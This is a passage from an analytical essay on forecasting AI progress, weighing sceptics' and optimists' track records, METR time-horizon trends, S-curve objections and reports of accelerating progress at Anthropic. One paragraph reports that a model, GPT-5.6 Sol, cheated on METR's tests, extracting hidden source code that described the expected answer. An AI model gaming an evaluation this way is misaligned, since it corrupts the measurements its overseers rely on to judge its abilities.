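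One way to handle the problem is to report the unsettled claims along with the settled ones. Miessler does this for his own forecasts in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*. Of 44 predictions, his AI system graded 22 as right or mostly right and 4 as wrong, and left 18 open. That makes 85% of the settled predictions right or mostly right, but the final score could be from 50% to 91%, depending on how the open ones turn out. The 85% should also be treated with some caution because his own AI did the grading.

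Both sides complain about predictions that nobody can check. In IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent AI sceptic, objected to the industry's forecast of profits by 2030 because the date is "just far enough off that it's going to be impossible to check". He has a point, but the forecast does give a date, and it will be wrong if the profits haven't come by then.

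### Doubts about different things

The second premise, that today's doubts are comparable to past ones, often fails because the past doubts were about something else. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction has clearly been right, and that AI has repeatedly done things people said it never would. To him, this makes it more puzzling that growth, job losses and changes in daily life haven't followed.

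Combining doubts about test scores with doubts about the wider economy gives a misleading number. Suppose 8 of 10 doubts about test scores proved wrong, but only 2 of 8 doubts about the economy did. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to all 18, gives the next doubt a 55% chance of being wrong. Applied separately, it gives 75% for a doubt about test scores and 30% for one about the economy. Forecasts of AI progress have shown roughly this pattern, except that most forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, so doubters can't claim a good record on all economic questions.

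Someone who expected little economic change because they thought AI would stay incapable was right for a reason that no longer holds. Their success is weaker evidence about the next few years than the success of someone who expected capable AI and slow adoption.

### Ed Zitron's record

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (September 2026), Luu compared Zitron's predictions with what happened and examined one case in detail to see how Zitron reasons. He chose Zitron as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. Luu said he had no strong position for or against AI progress, didn't work for an AI company or a supplier, and owned AI shares mainly through index funds.

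Luu's detailed example is a talk from November 2024, in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the companies' revenue.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026, on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
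| Meta | $135bn | $165bn | $201bn | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307bn | $350bn | $403bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228bn | $262bn | $305bn | 18% |

Operating profits rose too. Luu objects mainly to Zitron's reasoning, so arguing that Meta is dying slowly would not answer his main objection. Zitron relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, when Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine. Luu replies that even if this were true, Google could still grow through YouTube and its cloud business. Meta's 2023 figures, with revenue up 16% and profit up 62%, were already public when Zitron spoke, so he made a reasoning error given what he could have known. But the error was about technology companies and is little guide to what AI can do.

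Other items are closer to the AI dispute. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the review as saying that Zitron expected Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, to sell for a bargain price and considered even $10 billion implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. He also said that the AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026". *AI Bubble 2027* (Zitron, 2025) defined the bursting of the bubble as a series of events in which large technology companies pull back, investment dries up and AI companies wither. This had not happened by the end of June 2026. The sale of Cursor refutes his prediction about its price but not his claim that there is a bubble, because high prices are to be expected in a bubble.

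Luu left out false statements that Zitron made about the present. In January 2026, for instance, Zitron said that the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", although the best score on the computer-use test OSWorld had roughly tripled during 2025. The omission makes sense in a review of predictions, but such statements are some of the best evidence of poor reasoning, because they could be checked at the time.

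Most of the later predictions Luu saw were impossible to test or not yet due. The errors documented in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) run up to November 2025. Heer also quotes Zitron's newer claim that language models are probably a $30-billion-a-year industry once one removes "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic already take in more than three times that, but their revenue can't be used to test the claim because nobody can observe what the industry would earn without the financing Zitron objects to.

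Zitron's early doubts were easier to defend. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, which separately checked his articles from 2024 to 2026, grants that his first case was plausible. In 2024, companies were saying that they hardly used AI, and AI developers needed the technology to get much better before their money ran out. Zitron predicted that it wouldn't, but it did, and the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level.

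According to The Argument, Zitron then kept his conclusion but changed his reasons, and his 2026 articles rely much more on accusing AI companies of fraud. He suggested that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue, while admitting he had no proof. He also argues that companies are building too many data centres, but says that many of the planned ones aren't going ahead, which would reduce the overbuilding. These are better reasons to distrust him than a missed date, because they show that he stayed about as confident after an argument failed.

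How much Zitron's record matters depends on how people use his work. Luu's impression is that they cite him as an authority who has looked at the numbers. If so, they are taking his word for it, and his record is directly relevant. It is much less relevant to an argument that readers can check for themselves. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks Zitron is broadly right that OpenAI and Anthropic won't earn enough to pay for their commitments, partly because customers will switch to cheaper models. Zitron's mistakes about Meta and Cursor don't make that any less likely. His record is also weak evidence about other doubters, because his predictions largely come from a single view of the technology industry and are therefore highly correlated.

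### Optimists who were wrong

Doubters can point to a long list of failed predictions by AI optimists. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects many of the best known.

| Prediction | Due | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Still false |
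| Marvin Minsky, 1970: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average human | 1973–1978 | At best disputed, and 48 years late |
| Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, 2015: his son won't need a driving licence at 16 | 2020 | Driverless taxis run in several American cities, but most people still need a licence to get around by car |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | AI assists radiologists, whose numbers in the US have grown |

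Some of these examples need qualification. Minsky said the magazine that printed his 1970 forecast had misquoted him. Hinton's forecast combined a claim about AI's performance with advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad, because there is now a shortage of radiologists, but their number doesn't show whether an AI system can read a scan better than they can.

The self-driving forecasts were several years too early, and some of the companies behind them, such as General Motors' Cruise, gave up on robotaxis. Other companies eventually put driverless cars on the road, so someone who concluded in 2020 that the technology would never work would also have been wrong. This record is therefore stronger evidence against early dates than against the technology.

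As evidence, these failures have the same weaknesses as the doubters' failures. The Archive chose them because they failed. Simon and Minsky also made the same mistake, since both expected programs built from explicit rules and symbols to keep improving, and a proponent can fairly say that today's systems learn differently. But that defence doesn't cover the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that growing computing power would produce humanlike machines by about 2010. The Archive notes that computing power grew as he expected but the abilities didn't follow. His mistake is much closer to the ones that doubters accuse proponents of making today.

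Every past date predicted for human-level AI has been wrong, but that can't show that the current dates are wrong too. Until someone builds human-level AI, every predicted date that passes must be wrong, whether the technology is ten years away or a thousand. The failures do show that the people who named those dates were overconfident. Similarly, refuted claims that AI would never do something can't show that the remaining claims of that kind are wrong.

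### The coffee argument

Doubters also argue that because people have raised false alarms before, the alarm about AI is false too. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that forecasts by people who fear an AI disaster have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock at least cites the same people's forecasts on the same subject, while other doubters cite false alarms about almost anything.

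In 2024 Scott Alexander, who thinks AI could be very dangerous, wrote an essay about a version of this argument that he nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse". Someone had argued online that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander looked for a reading on which this made sense. The example might remind people that alarms can be false, but hardly anyone denies that. It might bring other false alarms to mind, but people would then also have to consider tobacco and leaded petrol, which were feared too little. The comparison would support the conclusion only if someone showed that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks almost nobody does this.

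Laplace's rule shows how little the coffee example can add to what someone already knows about false alarms. For someone who had never heard of any other alarm, one false alarm would raise the chance that the next is false from 50% to 67%. For someone who already knows of 100 alarms, half of them false, the coffee example raises it from 50% to only 50.5%, and only if they came across the case at random. If the person who mentions coffee was looking for a false alarm, the example should hardly change the estimate at all, because there was bound to be one to find.

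The record is even less useful for judging alarms about human extinction. Every past alarm of that kind was false, but if one had been true, nobody would be alive to consult the record.

Alexander admitted that his own side argues this way too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Alexander once thought this was a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But on its own it proves as little as the coffee example, since experts have also correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

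Two years later, Alexander himself used a track record against a doubter. In September 2026 Steven Pinker defended his scepticism about AI doom in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that later models no longer made the mistakes he had pointed to. In 2023, for example, Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

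This is better than the coffee argument because it compares the same person's doubts about the same line of models. Alexander also gives a reason to expect further progress, which is that the process behind the earlier gains is still running. But he chose the three examples himself, and they are weaker evidence than a simple tally suggests. Solving the puzzle about the afternoon doesn't show that a model has improved exponentially. By the standard of his 2024 essay, he would need to show that doubts of this kind usually turn out to be wrong. The forecasting contests provide some support for that for test scores, so he can reject the coffee argument and still use the track record against someone who says the next model won't be much better.

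A record of past mistakes is much weaker evidence against Pinker's doubts about catastrophe. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, says that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. He still thinks that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. AI could solve any number of puzzles without showing that he is wrong about this, because he could accept that AI will become far more intelligent than people and still deny that it would want to rule them.

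## The argument from the trend

Sceptics' past mistakes give people a reason to doubt their predictions, but not a forecast of what AI will do instead. People can make that forecast by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extending the trend to next year. A sceptic who expects much less then has to explain why progress will slow.

### Schrittwieser's argument

Schrittwieser's essay of September 2025 makes the argument in four steps:

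- AI's measured abilities have grown exponentially for years, both on METR's software tasks and on an OpenAI test of professional work from 44 occupations.
- Growth this steady is unlikely to stop suddenly, so it will probably last at least another year or two.
- Many people judge AI by the mistakes it makes now, or see little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress is over.
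- They therefore expect too little of the next few years.

If the time horizon doubles every seven months and a company releases a model every two months, each model's horizon is only 22% longer than the last one's. Hardly anyone would notice that in conversation, but after two years the horizon would be almost 11 times as long. Today's failures are also a poor guide to what models will soon be able to do. A model that completes two-hour tasks half the time will fail at most eight-hour tasks, but at the same pace, new models would complete eight-hour tasks half the time only 14 months later.

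Schrittwieser makes a forecast and offers an explanation of why other people get it wrong. The forecast can be right even if the explanation is mistaken. Someone who extends the trend correctly, then lowers the result because they expect a shortage of chips, may be wrong about the chips but has not misunderstood exponential growth.

Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and on the measure he was using, his forecast was if anything too cautious. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 138 minutes. At the long-run pace, reaching eight hours would have taken just under a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, with an estimate of 12 hours. The lower end of that estimate's interval was only five hours, however, and an eight-hour test task may be much easier than a day at work.

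### Do people misjudge exponential growth?

Psychologists call the error Schrittwieser describes "exponential-growth bias". In the classic experiments, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people short series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the growth by intuition. One series was a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be around 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The faster a series grew, the worse they did. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and people who dealt with growth processes in daily life did no better.

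Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the same bias in people's finances in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). They used an American household survey that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on $1,000 of furniture bought in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, rather than the tempting answer of 20%, because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year. Almost everyone underestimated the rate that their own answer implied. Households with a larger bias also borrowed more and saved less than similar households, though the survey can't show that the bias was the cause.

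Neither study tested judgements about AI, so the claim that the same bias explains low forecasts of AI progress is an inference. It is plausible for people who accept that the growth will continue and still guess low. But the participants in 1975 only had to continue a series, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about whether the series will continue. Someone can calculate the growth correctly and still doubt that it will continue.

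Forecasts of AI provide some indirect evidence. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey failed to extend the trend on hacking tests, as we would expect from the bias. Todd's forecasts were low for a different reason. He was unsure whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so he chose figures between what the faster and slower paces would give. A direct test would be to show two groups the same rising series, label it as AI progress for only one group, and ask both to continue it. If both groups guessed equally low, the cause would be the general bias, but if the AI group guessed lower, the cause would be something about AI.

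Explanations did little for Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, so the best protection is probably to calculate. Kucharski recommends the rule of 72, by which something that grows by x% a week doubles in about 72 ÷ x weeks. At 6% a week, it doubles in about 12 weeks.

### METR's measurements

Proponents most often extend METR's series of time horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. These are some of the new estimates at a 50% success rate.

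| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR also fitted exponential trends to the time horizon by fitting straight lines to its logarithm. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts.

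| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. That estimate was based on six data points and was hard to take seriously. With the 2025 models added, the faster pace looks much more solid, although it is still based on about two years of data.

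Some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed the set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 by about a month without any change in the models. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The software that runs the tests also has a small effect. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but they are a reason not to give much weight to a gap of 20% or 30% between two models.

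METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that an exponential fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which speeds up until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR has seen no slowdown that could show where the limit is, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. A good fit to past data is some reason to expect the same growth next year, but it can't rule out growth speeding up or slowing down later.

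### One year ahead

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A forecaster who extends the trend by a year multiplies this by 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Trend used | Doublings in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.86 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 2.79 | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4.12 | 93 hours |

All three forecasts extend an exponential from the same starting point, and the highest is almost five times the lowest. After two years, the slowest trend gives 70 hours, a little under two working weeks, and the fastest gives about 1,600 hours, most of a working year. People who agree that progress is exponential can therefore make very different forecasts for 2027. Cotra's median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was between the two slower trends.

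METR's later correction makes much less difference. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves. According to its post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, this lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the starting value by 20% reduces each forecast by the same proportion, so 93 hours would become 74. At the fastest trend, this is equivalent to a delay of 29 days.

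Checking the forecasts against later models is harder, because METR's tasks became too easy. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some models also cheated. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR also doesn't test every important model, and warns against treating its page as a complete record.

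On 20 November 2026 METR published new estimates based on a task set that, according to Newsroom America, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks has been doubling roughly every 110 days.

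GPT-6 Astra came out just over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. By then the trend since 2019 would have reached about 14 hours, the trend since 2023 about 24 hours, and the trend since 2024 about 49. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is closest to the fastest trend, and a forecast from the trend since 2019 would have been too low by a factor of almost three. The comparison is rough, because the figures are third-hand and come from different tasks, and the change of tasks in January had alone moved GPT-5's estimate by more than half. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their report that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Even so, the error would have to be very large for the evidence to fit a slowdown during 2026.

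### How quickly a trend forecast goes wrong

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much trust to put in such extrapolations in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by the same average amount plus a random amount. A forecaster estimates the average from *m* past yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead.

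The forecast can go wrong because new surprises accumulate, which adds *τ* times the variance of one year's surprise. It can also go wrong because the estimated average is slightly off. The variance of that estimate is the yearly variance divided by *m*, and since the forecaster applies the same wrong average every year, the error grows in proportion to *τ* and its variance in proportion to *τ*². Together they give

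variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*),

where *K*² is the variance of one year's surprise.

Six yearly data points give five yearly changes, so *m* is 5. The bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 for one five years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is about 2.9 times as large at five years as at one. The errors are in logarithms, so if one-year forecasts are typically out by a factor of 1.5, five-year forecasts will typically be out by a factor of 1.5 to the power 2.9, or about 3.2.

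Farmer and Lafond tested this on historical data for 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and solar panels. They made forecasts from past years, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what happened. The errors were somewhat larger than the simple formula implies, because surprises in consecutive years tended to be related. Once they allowed for this, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as they expected, and technologies with very different rates of progress followed the same pattern. Extending a trend was therefore a useful way to forecast, and forecasters could estimate the likely size of the errors in advance.

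The formula also helps in choosing between METR's trends. If one forecaster uses the last two yearly changes and another uses six, the typical error from the shorter record is only about 13% larger for a forecast one year ahead, but 38% larger for five years ahead. If progress did speed up in 2024, the older data would also pull the forecast down, so it makes sense to lean towards the recent trend for next year. The recent trend is much less reliable for 2031, and few people would defend multiplying by 17 every year until then.

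The same numbers are useful for judging doubters. Someone who forecast almost no improvement for 2026 needed a strong reason, because trend forecasts one year ahead have worked well for many technologies. Rejecting a five-year extrapolation is easier to justify. However, Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than test scores, and their formula assumes a constant average pace, so it doesn't allow for a trend that reaches a ceiling or permanently speeds up.

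### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

Many people thought AI progress sped up in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR's time horizons couldn't confirm this or rule it out, because the model was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled the previous leader's horizon within two months, but the estimate was so uncertain that Lee thought it impossible to tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

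Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, as in the rule of thumb Naam cites, these rates imply a doubling every 130 and 111 days. Both are within the range of METR's figures. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule came from models that METR had measured, but it does suggest that the time-horizon trend isn't peculiar to METR's tasks.

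Anthropic used a version of the index to check whether its own progress was speeding up. The summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the company's documentation for Mythos Preview reported an upward bend and attributed it to advances by human researchers rather than to help from AI. Anthropic also said there that most of the available tests were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain, and that the result depended on which tests were included.

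In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up, and one model should hardly change an estimate of the trend. The company may also have used unusually large amounts of computing power for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, suggesting that it was about five times larger. AI systems may also have begun to learn general skills for working on their own, in which case progress on tests of those skills would keep getting faster. Finally, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were improving the models three times as fast, though Todd doubted this.

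These explanations lead to different forecasts. After a one-off increase in computing power, progress should slow down, because the company has used up some of its future growth early. A company that is catching up should also slow down once it is level with the leaders. Suppose the best score in the industry rises by 14 points a year and a company starts seven points behind. To catch up in a year, it has to gain 21 points, so its score rises 1.5 times as fast as the industry's best, even though the industry has not sped up. If AI is speeding up research, the company should keep rising further above the old trend.

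Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up. Zvi always doubted that a single step up at Mythos was the only change, but he accepts that the public models alone fit that account. On that evidence, a doubter could reasonably say in the summer of 2026 that progress was fast but not accelerating.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The public data left out models Anthropic had built but not released. METR's researchers saw results for these during their eleven weeks at the company, and on 5 November they reported a clearer acceleration. Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were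 closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The unreleased models account for part of the increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the interval, but the additional models make it harder to explain the bend as a single jump at Mythos.

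METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in that period and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. But if a normal rate would have been 13 points a year, the lasting speed-up is only about 1.5. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it covers uncertainty about the two rates, not whether the earlier one was typical. METR adds that the index may overstate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. The index could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

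OpenAI's figures show no comparable doubling. Their rate of 16.4 points a year is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's 14, though the two rates come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Progress across the industry has therefore sped up much less than Anthropic's own, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. The most recent gains may also be in models that have not yet been released.

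The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two accounts could both be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without using more computing power to train its models. But they can't both be right about most of the acceleration unless much of the extra spending went on using AI.

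In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages and drew on internal data and around 15 interviews, but Anthropic redacted evidence from the public version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admits that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That is a sensible reason to withhold them,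 but readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

METR has some claim to that trust because, as Zvi notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR (2026) also had much better access than usual for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It tried to judge whether AI had already "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic, and could test the model on five tasks over ten business days.

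The report is strong enough that someone who still expects Anthropic's progress to continue at its 2024 pace should explain why. It gives weaker support for extending the new, steeper line, because that line is based on one year of data from one company. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast from a single yearly change is typically off by about 1.4 times the yearly surprise after one year and 5.5 times after five. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

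## The S-curve objection and how long a trend can be expected to last

Doubters often answer trend forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease, and slows down once few people are left to infect. AI progress almost certainly has a ceiling too, because nothing physical can keep doubling forever. But the objection only counts against a forecast for the next few years if the ceiling is near, and the existence of a ceiling is no evidence that it is.

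In the online discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one commenter says that a model with a bend is better than one without, because we know the bend will come. Another replies that this helps only if there is a principled reason to put the limit in a particular place, and that most attempts to place it have been far off. They could both be right, because a forecast of AI in 2050 has to include a bend, while a forecast for next year can leave it out unless there is a reason to expect it by then.

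A doubter also has to say which measure will flatten. Percentage scores on a test always flatten because they can't exceed 100%, but time horizons have no such limit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the steady line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the steep curve of time horizons show essentially the same trend on different scales. A straight line on the index is therefore not a sign that time horizons have stopped growing exponentially.

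### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve. If *y* is the quantity that grows, *L* is its ceiling and *k* is its initial growth rate, then

growth rate of *y* = *k* × (1 − *y* ÷ *L*).

The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. It is 1% below its initial value at 1% of the ceiling, and 50% below at half the ceiling. The halfway point is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest.

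Suppose that time horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of *L* hours, that they initially doubled every four months, and that the best model now has a horizon *y* of 12 hours. The curve's midpoint is then ln(*L* ÷ *y* − 1) ÷ *k* months away, where *k* is ln 2 ÷ 4.

| Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 10% | 4.44 months | 13 months |
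| 1,200 hours | 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 12,000 hours | 0.1% | 4.004 months | 40 months |

No existing measurement could distinguish these three cases. Even with the lowest ceiling, growth is only 10% below its initial rate about 13 months before the midpoint, and METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened one of its doubling-time estimates by 21%. But someone who puts the ceiling a hundred times higher than a doubter does should expect the midpoint only 27 months later.

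Other S-curves can give even less warning. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe one that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited perfect measurements would contain no information about the ceiling. They also simulated an epidemic in a population of two groups, under two sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation. The case numbers were the same for about 18 days and then diverged widely.

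Sandberg and colleagues find that fitting an S-curve to early data usually puts the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. A paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By the following year there had been at least ten times as many cases. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak since.

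Knowing more about the process behind a curve helps in estimating its ceiling. Another simulation estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve 500 times, each time from five noisy points before the curve's midpoint. The true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, although any single estimate was much less certain than these averages. A doubter who wants to show that AI is close to its ceiling therefore needs evidence about what drives progress, in addition to the curve itself.

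### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had also fitted a sigmoid and reported an inflection point far in the future.

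The two results may differ because of the scale. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared errors in minutes. A curve that gives eight minutes for a model whose horizon is four is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total. One that gives 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 140 is wrong by 7% but adds 100. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons rose roughly in a straight line when measured in minutes. A logistic curve is straightest around its midpoint, so the best fit puts the midpoint among those models.

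On their own measure, Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR chose its curve to minimise a different kind of error. METR uses logarithms for its exponential trend, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does for this data, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a late one.

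Later models did much better than the curve allows. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint with a measured horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. METR's new task set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve on its own, but a seven-hour ceiling is very hard to reconcile with the reports that models could finish week-long tasks by the autumn.

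The paper also contains a more plausible model, in which a system's capability is the product of two parts, the base language model and reasoning. Reasoning is the ability to work through a problem step by step before answering, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning began to drive progress just as base models' improvement slowed, so the combined trend looked like a single exponential.

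This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so AI models released early that year don't test it. Later reports of week-long tasks count against it, but not decisively, because Ge and colleagues say that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as such a breakthrough, a defender of the model could attribute any further gains to one.

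The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first and then at a declining percentage rate, as one component after another levels off. But in METR's data the growth rate has risen, with shorter doubling times since 2024. The full model can still fit the data if reasoning improved much faster than base models had, but then the speed of that one component explains the recent trend, and the theorem does little to support the forecast.

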